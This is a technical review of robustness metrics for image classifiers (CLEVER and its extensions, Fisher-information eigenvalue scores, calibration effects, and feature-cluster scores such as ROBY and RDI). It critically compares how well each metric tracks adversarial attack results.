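| Network | Attack distance | CLEVER | CLEVER ÷ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.74 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.48 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.56 |
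| MNIST, bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.195 | 0.072 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, defensive distillation | 0.285 | 0.130 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.159 | 0.045 | 0.28 |

Four networks make six pairs. CLEVER and the attack agree on which network is more robust in four of the six MNIST pairs and five of the six CIFAR-10 pairs. Random scores would agree with the attack on three of six pairs on average, so these results are encouraging but weak evidence.

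Two of the three disagreements involve a network with one hidden layer. CLEVER comes much closer to the attack distance for these networks than for the deeper ones, which raises their relative scores. A comparison between designs can therefore partly reflect how far the score falls below the attack distance for each design.

### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow showed that a trivial change to a network can make CLEVER fail completely. Take an ordinary, undefended classifier $g$ and round its input first:

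$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}.$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $c = 255$, $h$ only reduces each pixel to 8-bit precision, which is how most image files store it anyway, so the classifier is about as easy to fool as before. But $h$ is a step function, which is flat except at its jumps. A random point almost never lands on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero. CLEVER's formula then returns the highest possible score, $R$, as if the classifier were constant near the input.

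A function with jumps isn't Lipschitz continuous, so CLEVER's theorem doesn't cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous with a very large constant. Narrower ramps make it less likely that any sample will land on one.

For images, though, the ramps have to be very narrow for the samples to miss them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and the gradient is zero only if all of them miss the ramps. If the ramps are a fifth as wide as the steps, as Goodfellow drew them, about 600 values in every sample will be on a ramp, and the steep slopes there will lower the score instead of raising it. For an even chance that all 512,000 samples miss the ramps, the ramps could take up only about half a billionth of each step. A computer's usual 32-bit numbers can't represent ramps that narrow at most pixel values, so in practice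 they turn back into jumps, which makes the plain staircase the more realistic threat.

Goodfellow's broader objection, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", doesn't depend on staircases. The Inception-v3 results show that CLEVER's estimate can be too high even on an unmodified network.

### What the reply settles

The CLEVER team replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER*. Besides the earlier points about logits and sampling, they explain that they designed CLEVER for "white-box" use, by someone who knows how the network processes its input and can therefore see the staircase and work around it.

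The workaround is a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which researchers originally developed to attack networks with masked gradients. The program applies the rounding as usual when it computes the network's output. When it computes the gradient, it pretends that the rounding step returns its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x f(h(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z=h(x)}.$$

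Here $f$ is the network without the rounding. The approximation is reasonable if $h(x)$ is close to $x$.

The team tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, with 100 images and two transformations that mask gradients. One keeps only the three highest bits of each colour value, and the other applies JPEG compression. These are the average ℓ2 scores:

| | Most likely wrong class | Random class | Least likely class |
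|---|---|---|---|
| No transformation | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
| 3-bit colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

With BPDA, both transformations lowered the score by 19% to 28%. BPDA therefore deals with the staircase in the form Goodfellow described, provided the user knows it is there. The team gave only one attack distance per target class, so the experiment doesn't show whether the transformed networks were really easier to fool by a similar amount.

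BPDA also changes what the score describes, because it measures the slope of the network without the rounding. With 3-bit colour, a pixel value of 32 stays at 32 but 31 becomes 0, so changing a pixel by one level can change the network's input by 32 levels. The real minimum distortion could therefore be much smaller than the estimate from the network without rounding.

The more serious limitation is that the user has to know which component masks the gradient. A network's designer usually knows this, but an outside auditor may not, particularly if a vendor has hidden a rounding step deep inside the model. Sometimes there is no such component, so BPDA has nothing to replace. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a network trained with FGSM examples at 8/255 had an accuracy of 73.0% under FGSM and 0.0% under AutoAttack, because it had learned to mask its gradients during training. CLEVER's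 random sampling might find the steep slopes around the image and give a suitably low score, but the reply didn't test this kind of masking.

The reply also doesn't turn the estimate into a bound, which requires a proof about every point in the neighbourhood. Fast-Lip, a method from 2018, works out which neurons in a ReLU network must stay on or off for every input within the chosen distance. It then assumes the worst case for the undecided neurons, which could be either on or off, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* explains. Suppose that the neurons that are always on give the margin a slope of 3 along one pixel, and that two undecided neurons could add up to 2 or subtract up to 4. The slope must lie between −1 and 5, so its size is at most 5, regardless of which gradients are sampled. This bound can be loose, because the undecided neurons may never reach their worst combination.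 More recent certified methods, such as the local version of ECLipsE by Xu and Sivaranjani, aim to give tighter bounds.

### Sampled gradients in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use CLEVER as a standard comparison, but often in a reduced form. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) samples 100 points within 0.1 of each input and takes the largest gradient norm. It omits the Weibull fit, which compensates for steeper points that the sample missed, so any error makes the estimated constant too low and the resulting safe distance too large. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports an average distance for each type of network traffic as its CLEVER score. It interprets a low score as a sign that the samples cluster tightly in feature space, which the original formula doesn't measure. Published CLEVER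 scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same radius, number of samples and fitting method.

In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra sampling is worthwhile. They ranked groups of image classifiers with CLEVER and with the simpler score that divides the margin by a single gradient norm, using ten unlabelled photographs at a time. CLEVER agreed with a 50-step PGD attack on 81.3% of pairs of models, and the simpler score on 79.4%. CLEVER took 239 seconds to score 14 models, nearly nine times as long as the simpler score, which took 27 seconds. However, they sampled only about 500 gradients, while the 2018 experiments sampled 512,000, so CLEVER might do better with more samples.

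Both scores did badly on large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in free text. CLEVER's agreement fell to 43%, worse than guessing, and the simpler score's agreement fell to 59%. These models have no fixed list of rival answers, so they have no natural margin. Wang and colleagues had to use 10 minus the loss on the model's chosen answer as a rough substitute.

Their own score, Structural Gradient Alignment, ignores the gradient's length. It turns the image into a map of its edges, does the same with the signs of the loss gradient, and measures how well the two maps match. The idea is that robust models tend to be sensitive along the outlines of objects, while fragile ones are sensitive in scattered spots. The version that needs no known rankings ordered an average of 87% of pairs of classifiers and 73% of pairs of large vision-language models the same way as PGD.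 Shuffling the positions of the gradient's entries lowered average agreement across all the groups from 84% to 62%, so the spatial pattern matters.

This score doesn't give a distance, and no theorem yet connects it to the minimum distortion. All but three of the 38 models contained adversarially trained image networks, so the experiment mostly tested whether the scores could rank genuine defences by strength and didn't test whether they could detect fake ones.

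Other work keeps the distance but adds curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. *On Extensions of CLEVER* proves a second-order version of the theorem for networks with smooth activation functions. If the margin is $m$, the gradient norm at the input is $b$, and the curvature within distance $R$ is at most $\kappa$, the safe ℓ2 distance is

$$\min\left(\frac{-b+\sqrt{b^2+2\kappa m}}{\kappa},\; R\right).$$

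A margin of 2, a gradient of 3 and a maximum curvature of 2 give a score of 0.56, if $R$ is larger than that. The program still has to estimate the maximum curvature by sampling. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the second-order score was higher than the original for 82% of images when the target was the most likely wrong class, but for only 24% when it was random. The formula would be misleading for ReLU networks, which consist of flat pieces joined at kinks. Random points almost never land on a kink, so the sampled curvature would be zero, as in the staircase problem.

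Quad-CLEVER, from Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, drops the sampling. It measures the slope and curvature only at the input, along the direction in which the margin falls fastest, and solves for the point where the resulting curve reaches zero:

$$\frac{2m}{b+\sqrt{b^2-2\kappa m}}.$$

In this formula, the curvature $\kappa$ is positive if the margin falls more and more slowly and negative if it falls faster and faster. With a margin of 2 and a slope of 4, the estimated distance is 0.5 if $\kappa$ is 0, 0.67 if it is 3, and 0.33 if it is −12. The calculation takes one gradient and one further derivative. Xu and colleagues don't present the result as a certified distance.

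The Quad-CLEVER experiment used a detector that finds pedestrians in street scenes, with the margin defined as the logarithm of the detector's confidence minus the logarithm of its threshold. On two datasets, the score's rank correlation with the number of steps the PGD attack needed to make the detector miss a person was 0.975 and 0.922, where 1 would mean an identical order. Part of this agreement is almost automatic, because PGD followed similar gradients with a fixed step size, so the number of steps it took was roughly the distance divided by the step size. With a second attack that had a different objective, the correlations were 0.607 and 0.701. The experiment ranked images for a single model, so it doesn't show that a defender can use Quad-CLEVER to identify the safer of two models.

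## Can the output probabilities show where a classifier is most sensitive?

CLEVER has to repeat its calculation for every rival class because a margin compares only two classes, whereas the output probabilities cover all the classes at once. These probabilities can show the direction in which a classifier's output changes fastest near an input, but they are much less useful for estimating how far an adversary has to move the input in that direction.

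### Finding the most sensitive direction

The standard measure of a change in probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If a perturbation changes the probability of each class $k$ from $p_k$ to $q_k$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. It doesn't measure whether the predicted class changes. With two classes, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 99% to 60% gives a divergence of 0.46 without changing the prediction, while a fall from 51% to 49% changes the prediction but gives a divergence of only 0.0008.

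For a small perturbation $\delta$, the *Fisher information matrix* gives a good approximation. Statisticians normally use this matrix to study how a model's probabilities depend on its parameters, but here the input values take the parameters' place:

$$F(x) = \sum_k p_k\, g_k g_k^\top, \qquad g_k = \nabla_x \ln p_k, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta.$$

The approximation comes from expanding each $\ln q_k$ in powers of $\delta$. The first-order terms cancel when weighted by the probabilities, because the probabilities always add to 1. The second-order terms leave $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\delta$, where $\delta^\top F\delta$ is the sum of $p_k(g_k\cdot\delta)^2$, roughly the average squared change in the log-probabilities.

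An eigenvector of $F$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. Any perturbation of ℓ2 length $\varepsilon$ splits into perpendicular pieces along the eigenvectors, and each piece adds about half its squared length times the matching eigenvalue to the divergence. The adversary therefore maximizes the divergence by putting the whole perturbation along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$. The divergence is then about $\frac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$.

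In the earlier two-dimensional classifier, the top eigenvector at $(3, 2)$ lies along $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is the line to the nearest point on the decision boundary. Its eigenvalue is 0.166. For a step of 0.1 towards the boundary, the formula gives a divergence of 0.00083, close to the true value of 0.00099. For the full step of 1 that reaches the boundary, it gives 0.083, but the true value is 0.65. In this example, the eigenvector gives the right direction, but the formula estimates the size of the effect accurately only close to the input.

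Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, tested the eigenvector by using it as the direction of an attack. An eigenvector defines a line, so they moved each input whichever way along it raised the loss. On MNIST, the smallest change that fooled the network averaged 1.80 along the eigenvector and 2.11 along the loss gradient. On ImageNet the two were almost equal, at 0.47 and 0.48. The eigenvector is therefore a slightly better guide than the gradient, at least for attacks that take a single step.

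### From one image to a whole model

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues turned the top eigenvalue into a score for whole models in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*. They write the eigenvalue as $\lVert F(x)\rVert_2$ and average it over a set $S$ of images in two ways:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\lVert F(x)\rVert_2, \qquad R_{\text{spec}} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\frac{1}{\lVert F(x)\rVert_2}.$$

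A robust model should have a low $R_{\text{norm}}$ and a high $R_{\text{spec}}$, but the two measures can rank models differently because a few images with tiny eigenvalues can dominate $R_{\text{spec}}$. For example, if one model has eigenvalues of 1 and 0.0001 on two images and another has 0.1 on both, the first has a worse $R_{\text{norm}}$ (0.5 against 0.1) but a far better $R_{\text{spec}}$ (about 5,000 against 10).

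Zhang and colleagues also relate the eigenvalue to the Jacobian $J$, the table of rates at which each logit changes with each input value:

$$\lVert F(x)\rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\max_k p_k(1-p_k)\,\lVert J(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

The main text of the paper leaves out the factor of 2, and the bound can fail without it. For example, if two classes have the logits $w\cdot x/2$ and $-w\cdot x/2$, the bound without this factor is half the true eigenvalue. The term $p_k(1-p_k)$ is largest when a class has a probability of 50% and is close to zero when the classifier gives one class a probability near 100%. Zhang and colleagues interpret high confidence as a sign of a stable, robust region.

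The networks take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, so $F$ has about 23 billion entries. But $F$ is a sum of one rank-one matrix per class, and the weighted gradients that form these matrices sum to zero, so with $K$ classes it has at most $K-1$ nonzero eigenvalues. A $K \times K$ matrix, only 10 × 10 for CIFAR-10, has the same nonzero eigenvalues.

With many classes, power iteration is faster than solving for all the eigenvalues. The program starts with the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability as its trial direction. It takes the dot product of this direction with each class's gradient and multiplies the result by that class's probability. The new direction is the sum of the gradients weighted by these numbers, rescaled to length 1. The program repeats these steps until the estimated eigenvalue settles.

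The score needs a gradient for every class, so computing it can take longer than running an attack. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, scoring 500 images took about three times as long as attacking them with 20 steps of PGD. Zhao and colleagues cut a similar calculation on ImageNet from 47.8 seconds to 3.2 by sampling about a fifth as many classes as the dataset contains.

A black-box version needs only the output probabilities. It moves the input a tiny distance forwards and backwards along a random direction $u$, estimates the slope of each log-probability from the difference, and combines the squared slopes into $u^\top F u$. The score is the largest value over many random directions. But a random direction in 150,528 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the top eigenvector. For ResNet18, the black-box score was 0.0056 on chest X-rays and 0.0032 on CIFAR-100, compared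 with 5.95 and 0.73 for the version with gradients. Both versions rank the datasets in the same order, but the black-box scores are hundreds of times too small, which makes the model look much safer.

### The predicted order and the measured one

Zhang and colleagues predicted that DenseNet121 would be the least robust of four well-known designs, followed by VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. The first three are convolutional networks and the last is a transformer. They based this prediction on upper bounds for the Jacobian, which are as loose as other products of layer norms. But the ranking appears to follow the number of layers or blocks that the paper counts in each design (59, 16, 12 and 12), not the bounds. If every weight matrix had a norm of 1, the paper's formulas would give bounds of 1 for VGG16, about 2,000 for ResNet18, 160 million for ViT-B-16 and $3\times10^{17}$ for DenseNet121,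 which would make VGG16 the most robust of the four.

It did so in the main experiment too. The networks had trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, and the last two columns give the share of correctly classified images that each attack fooled:

| Network | $R_{\text{norm}}$ | $R_{\text{spec}}$ | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
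| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

Except for VGG16, $R_{\text{norm}}$ matches the prediction. $R_{\text{spec}}$ ranks ResNet18 ahead of ViT-B-16 and gives the same order as the Carlini-Wagner attack. The PGD ranking differs from that of $R_{\text{spec}}$ on one of the six pairs of networks and from that of $R_{\text{norm}}$ on two. PGD is the fairer test because the networks were trained against a different attack, but Zhang and colleagues set its results aside for that same reason.

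Separate $R_{\text{spec}}$ measurements on CIFAR-10 give 11.44 for ViT-B-16, 9.61 for ResNet18, 1.40 for DenseNet121 and 1.04 for VGG16. The paper describes this as consistent with the prediction, although VGG16 is now last. PGD fooled an ordinarily trained VGG16 on 77% of images and the other three on 99% or more. On MNIST, ViT-B-16 had the best score, 35.66 against 5.07 for VGG16, but PGD fooled it on 89% of images and VGG16 on 1%. If these scores describe the same ordinarily trained networks, which the paper doesn't specify, the network with the best score was not the one that best resisted PGD on either dataset.

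The paper's correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 are weaker support than they seem. They are between the reciprocal of each image's eigenvalue and a score for that image based on the Lipschitz constant, not the results of attacks. Both scores use gradients at the same image, so some agreement is almost automatic.

A better test holds the architecture fixed and uses a stronger attack. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six kinds of adversarial training. They measured the median top eigenvalue and the accuracy under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

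| Training method | Median eigenvalue | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SCP | 0.029 | 70.5% |
| SPP | 0.113 | 70.2% |
| PIFGSM | 0.133 | 64.2% |
| PGD | 0.144 | 62.4% |
| MIFGSM | 0.226 | 64.1% |
| TRADES | 0.301 | 64.9% |

SCP and SPP, the team's own methods, have the lowest eigenvalues and the highest accuracies, though SCP's low eigenvalue is expected because it trains on perturbations along the top eigenvector. Among the other four methods, TRADES has the highest eigenvalue but also the best accuracy, and ranking by eigenvalue predicts which method is more accurate in only two of the six pairs. These results cover only one architecture, but they suggest that the eigenvalue can distinguish methods whose robustness differs greatly, but not those whose robustness is similar.

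Wei's team includes two researchers from the June paper but expects nearly the opposite ranking of architectures. It argues that DenseNet's many connections between layers should steady its gradients, while a transformer's gradients should be noisier because every part of the image interacts with every other. It found that gradient size varied most from batch to batch in ViT-B-16 and least in ResNet-18.

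### When confidence looks like robustness

A small calculation, which doesn't come from any of these papers, exposes a more basic problem. Take a two-class logistic model with a single logit $z = w\cdot x + b$ and a probability of $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the predicted class. Its Fisher matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue:

$$\lambda = p(1-p)\,\lVert w\rVert_2^2.$$

At a logit of 2, $p$ is 0.881 and the eigenvalue is about $0.105\,\lVert w\rVert_2^2$. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by 10 raises the logit to 20, so $p(1-p)$ drops to about $2.06\times10^{-9}$, while the squared length of the weights rises a hundredfold. In terms of the original $w$, the eigenvalue is now about $2.06\times10^{-7}\,\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, roughly 500,000 times smaller, but the decision boundary hasn't moved and the minimum distortion is still $2/\lVert w\rVert_2$.

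Rescaling the logits therefore changes the eigenvalue. Dividing them by 10 also lowers it, by a factor of about 42, so a vendor could improve the score for this input by making the model either more confident or less confident.

The two dataset scores can imply opposite changes in robustness. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and the test set has two inputs, with logits of 0.1 and 2. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises $R_{\text{norm}}$ from 0.18 to 9.8, which makes the model look about 55 times more vulnerable. It also raises $R_{\text{spec}}$ from 6.8 to 2.4 million, which makes the model look far more robust.

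The logistic model also helps to explain why the eigenvalue can work well within a single network. Zhao and colleagues plotted it for 800 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 against the smallest perturbation that fooled the network. That perturbation shrank roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of the eigenvalue rose. In a confident logistic model, $p(1-p)$ is close to $e^{-z}$, and $z$ equals $\lVert w\rVert_2$ times the distance $D$ to the boundary. Therefore

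$$\ln\lambda \;\approx\; 2\ln\lVert w\rVert_2 - \lVert w\rVert_2\, D,$$

which is also a straight line. Within one model, a larger eigenvalue means a nearer boundary. Between models, $\lVert w\rVert_2$ can differ, and the line shifts with it. An eigenvalue of 0.01 corresponds to a distance of about 4.6 if the weights have length 1, but only 0.92 if they have length 10. So the eigenvalue may tell a defender which images are most at risk in one network without telling the defender which of two networks is safer.

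Confidence can also interfere with training. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* (2019) adds the trace of $F$ to the training loss. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it is at least as large as the biggest one. The paper reports that adversarial examples fooled the retrained network less often. But a network can lower this penalty on most images by enlarging its logits, which may hamper an attack without making the network harder to fool.

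### What calibration repairs

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much confidence alone can hamper attacks on text classifiers. Dividing all the logits by a small number, called the *temperature*, before softmax made a film-review classifier extremely confident without changing any of its decisions. Its accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3%.

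They then calibrated the model by choosing the temperature that minimised loss on labelled validation examples, and ran the attack on the calibrated copy. The resulting adversarial examples reduced the original model's accuracy to 20.5%. Developers can also make a model seem robust in this way by accident. One published training method made the model almost 100% confident on average. Its accuracy under the attack was 61.1%, but fell to 23.1% after calibration.

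Calibration would fully fix the logistic example. Multiplying every logit by 10 also multiplies the best temperature by 10, so the calibrated probabilities and the eigenvalue stay the same. However, calibration requires labelled examples, which the Fisher score doesn't otherwise need.

Requiring every vendor to use a temperature of 1 wouldn't prevent rescaling, because a vendor could multiply the final layer's weights by 10 instead. Adjusting each classifier's temperature until its median margin on a shared test set equals 1 would cancel the rescaling and wouldn't require labels.

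Neither remedy handles changes that affect some inputs more than others. For instance, cubing the logit of a two-class model changes no decisions, but no single temperature can undo it. Calibration can also fail in practice. When Raina and colleagues made the model severely underconfident, its accuracy under the attack rose to 25.2%, and calibration left it at 27.6%. They lowered it to 20.9% only by choosing the temperature that made an attack most effective, which isn't an option when scoring a model without attacks.

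With two classes, a defender can remove the effect of confidence directly:

$$|z|\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda}} = \frac{|z|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}.$$

This is the exact distance to the boundary. It equals the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient, so for two classes the Fisher matrix adds nothing to that simpler score.

### Searching for the largest change

Two earlier scores measure how much a network's output changes over a finite distance instead of extrapolating from a single point. Computing either one requires searching for the perturbation that changes the output most. This search is much like an attack, except that it doesn't look for a wrong answer.

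The metric from Yu and colleagues described earlier is the inverse of the largest KL divergence found within the budget. With normalised logits, it revealed the weakness of the distilled digit classifier that had looked robust under PGD. That network scored 70.5, and one with another defence that makes gradients vanish scored 87.0. Both scores were below an undefended network's 89.8 and far below an adversarially trained network's 958.4.

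The score is less reliable for comparing different architectures. On CIFAR-10, it correctly ranked three levels of defence within each of three architectures. But it rated an adversarially trained ConvNet (182.6) as more robust than a ResNet18 with the same defence (162.7), although the ResNet18 kept 43.1% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack and the ConvNet kept 38.7%.

The other score borrows from chaos theory, which studies systems in which small initial differences grow rapidly. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, treats a network's layers as steps in time and follows how far a perturbed image drifts from the original. In one ResNet18, the difference grew about 747-fold between input and output. The *susceptibility ratio* for one input is

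$$\frac{|h(x+\delta)-h(x)|}{|\delta|},$$

where $h$ is the network's output and both lengths are root-mean-square values. Kent takes the geometric mean over many images and perturbation sizes. The perturbations are adversarial: five gradient steps push the output as far as possible from its original value. Random perturbations serve only as a comparison.

In simple convolutional networks with 32 channels, trained on photographs of food, the ratio rose from 579 with two layers to 3,163 with 32 layers, then fell to 2,046 with 64 layers. Depth mattered much less in ResNets, whose ratios stayed between 781 and 893 from 18 layers to 152. Across the networks, the ratio had a strong negative correlation (−0.911) with accuracy under attack at one perturbation size. Kent left testing adversarially trained networks to future work.

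Like a Lipschitz constant, the susceptibility ratio grows with the scale of the logits, so it makes a confident model look worse. Kent estimates a safe distance for the input by taking the distance from the output to the nearest tie between classes and dividing it by the ratio, which cancels the scale. If the output is 0.474 from a tie and the ratio is 25, the estimate is 0.019. Kent acknowledges that such estimates are substantially too high, because the ratio is an average rather than a maximum. If half the inputs have a ratio of 5 and the other half have a ratio of 125, the geometric mean is 25, and the estimated safe distance is five times too large for every input with a ratio of 125.

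## Can distances between classes inside the network serve as a score?

A network's last layer is usually a linear classifier applied to a list of internal features, the *feature vector*. The exact linear formula therefore gives the distance from that vector to the decision boundary, even when nobody can compute the input's own distance to it. If each class's feature vectors form a tight cluster and the clusters are well separated, most vectors will be far from the boundary. Some researchers have proposed scores based on the idea that such a network should also be hard to fool.

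### From ROBY to RDI

In *ROBY*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) pass ordinary test images through the network and record the feature vectors that enter the output layer. They average each class's vectors to find its centre, then compute the average distance from the vectors to that centre. For each pair of classes, they add the two average distances and subtract the distance between the centres. If the vectors of two classes lie 2 units from their centres on average, and the centres are 10 units apart, the result is $2 + 2 - 10 = -6$. The ROBY score is the average result over all pairs, and a lower score should mean a more robust network.

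The published formula defines the within-class term as 1 minus the distance, which would make the score worse as the clusters tighten. The published algorithm uses the distance itself, as the explanation in the text requires.

ROBY's algorithm also normalises the pair values before averaging them. According to *RDI*, it does this separately for each model, turning the lowest value into 0 and the highest into 1. Pair values of −6, −4 and −2 in one network and 2, 4 and 6 in another would both become 0, 0.5 and 1. Both networks would then score 0.5, although the second one's clusters overlap much more. ROBY scores therefore can't be used to compare the vulnerability of different models.

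RDI avoids this normalisation. Let $N_k$ be the set of inputs that the network assigns to class $k$, $E(x)$ the feature vector of input $x$, $\bar E_k$ the centre of class $k$, and $\bar E_0$ the average of the $K$ class centres. Then

$$\text{IntraD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{1}{|N_k|}\sum_{x\in N_k}\lVert E(x)-\bar E_k\rVert_2, \qquad \text{InterD} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert \bar E_k-\bar E_0\rVert_2,$$

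$$\text{RDI} = \frac{\text{InterD}-\text{IntraD}}{\max(\text{InterD},\,\text{IntraD})}.$$

In the two-class example, each centre is 5 units from the midpoint, so RDI is $(5-2)/5 = 0.6$. Multiplying every feature by 10 leaves RDI at 0.6.

RDI also computes only one distance per centre, while ROBY computes one for every pair of centres. For Tiny-ImageNet, a photograph collection with 200 classes, RDI needs 200 distances instead of 19,900, and it took 8.8 seconds compared with 220 seconds for ROBY. With ten classes, the two took about the same time.

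It is unclear which layer RDI uses. Song and colleagues call it the penultimate layer, but they also write that each vector has one number per class, which is the size of the logit vector. The usual penultimate layer of ResNet50, one of their networks, outputs 2,048 numbers.

### Perfect rankings and weak attacks

Both scores ranked networks in the same order as attacks did in their inventors' experiments. Chen and colleagues trained ten network designs on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. ROBY put all ten in the same order as PGD's success rate on every dataset, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.98. It took about 0.2 seconds per network, while PGD took 16 to 31 seconds. RDI also matched the attacks' order exactly, on the image datasets described earlier and on five networks that recognise spoken commands. Based on the published times for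 each network, PGD's average should be 118 seconds instead of 133, which makes RDI about 27 times as fast as PGD.

However, Song and colleagues also computed ROBY for their own networks. Their published figures show that, on the three datasets Chen and colleagues had used, ROBY ordered only 22 of 45 pairs of networks correctly, which is no better than guessing. A perfect ranking in the paper that introduces a score is therefore weak evidence that the score will work elsewhere, and this applies to RDI too.

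The attacks were also poorly set up. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used PGD steps of size 2 with a budget of 1, so every step moved the pixels to the edge of the permitted range. Song and colleagues allowed a change of 0.1, about three times the customary budget, but their ten PGD steps of 0.0025 could move a pixel by at most 0.025. PGD fooled their undefended AlexNet on only 73% of images, although undefended networks normally lose almost all their accuracy at much smaller budgets.

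The two papers disagree about which designs are robust. Both tested ResNet101, ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, but their PGD results ranked five of the six pairs of networks in opposite orders. Each paper's score agreed with its own PGD results. The differences may come from how the networks were trained, but the scores may also have tracked how well each network resisted a weak attack.

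Comparisons between defended and undefended networks are a little more useful. Adversarial training improved ROBY for 29 of 30 networks, and *RDI* reports an improvement in its own score for almost all networks. But the change in ROBY was often tiny. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, ROBY went from 0.4138 to 0.4133. An adversarially trained SqueezeNet scored 0.600, worse than nine of the ten undefended CIFAR-10 networks. So ROBY may show that a particular design has been adversarially trained, but a buyer who used it to choose between designs could easily pick an undefended network over a defended one.

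### Tight clusters that break

The best evidence against relying on clusters comes from networks with almost ideal clusters. When training continues long after a network has stopped making mistakes on the training data, the features of each class converge towards a single point, and these points spread out as evenly as possible. Researchers call this *neural collapse*.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained two network designs on CIFAR-10 until they reached neural collapse. They then used PGD to alter each training image so that the network would classify it as the next class on the list, within the customary budget of 8/255. Every attack succeeded. The features moved from their own cluster to near the target cluster, while random noise of similar size barely moved them. Tight, well-separated clusters are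 therefore not enough to make a network robust.

Tight clusters aren't necessary for robustness either. TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in the output probabilities under attack, also produces robust networks. Their clusters were roughly ten times as loose as those from standard adversarial training, by the measure Su and colleagues used.

These results mainly concern training images, whereas ROBY and RDI use test images, on which neural collapse is weaker. But Su and colleagues found that robust training left clusters of test images even looser than ordinary training did, which is hard to reconcile with the RDI results. The conflict could arise because the two papers measured looseness differently, or because Su and colleagues trained for an unusually long time.

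### Where the distance gets lost

Cluster scores can fail because they measure distances after the network has stretched them. Suppose every image has two pixels, and the second is always a tenth of the first. Class A contains the images $(1, 0.1)$ and $(3, 0.3)$, and class B contains $(-1, -0.1)$ and $(-3, -0.3)$. One network's only feature is the first pixel, and another's is ten times the second pixel. Both answer A if the feature is positive and B otherwise. The two features are equal on all four images, so both networks get the same cluster score. But to change the answer for $(1, 0.1)$, an attacker must lower the first pixel by 1 in the first network and the second pixel by only 0.1 in the second.

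The two networks compute the same features, 1, 3, −1 and −3, for the four images, so their clusters are identical and both have an RDI of 0.5. But to change the answer for $(1, 0.1)$, an adversary has to move the first pixel by 1 to cross the first network's boundary, and the second pixel by only 0.1 to cross the second's. At every image, fooling the second network takes a tenth of the change. This difference can't appear in the samples, because the two pixels follow the same pattern in all of them and the adversary breaks that pattern.

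In *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) studied why networks work on new data. They noted that a wide separation between classes at the output doesn't guarantee a large distance to the boundary at the input, and they gave a correction, which is to divide the output's distance from the decision boundary in output space by the largest Jacobian norm near the input. This is the earlier bound $m(x)/(\sqrt{2}L)$ with a local Lipschitz constant. In the example, the output at $(1, 0.1)$ is 1 from the boundary in both networks, and the Jacobian norms are 1 and 10, so the bound gives the correct distances of 1 and 0.1. The published version of the bound is twice as large as it should be, because it multiplies the margin by $\sqrt 2$ instead of dividing by it.

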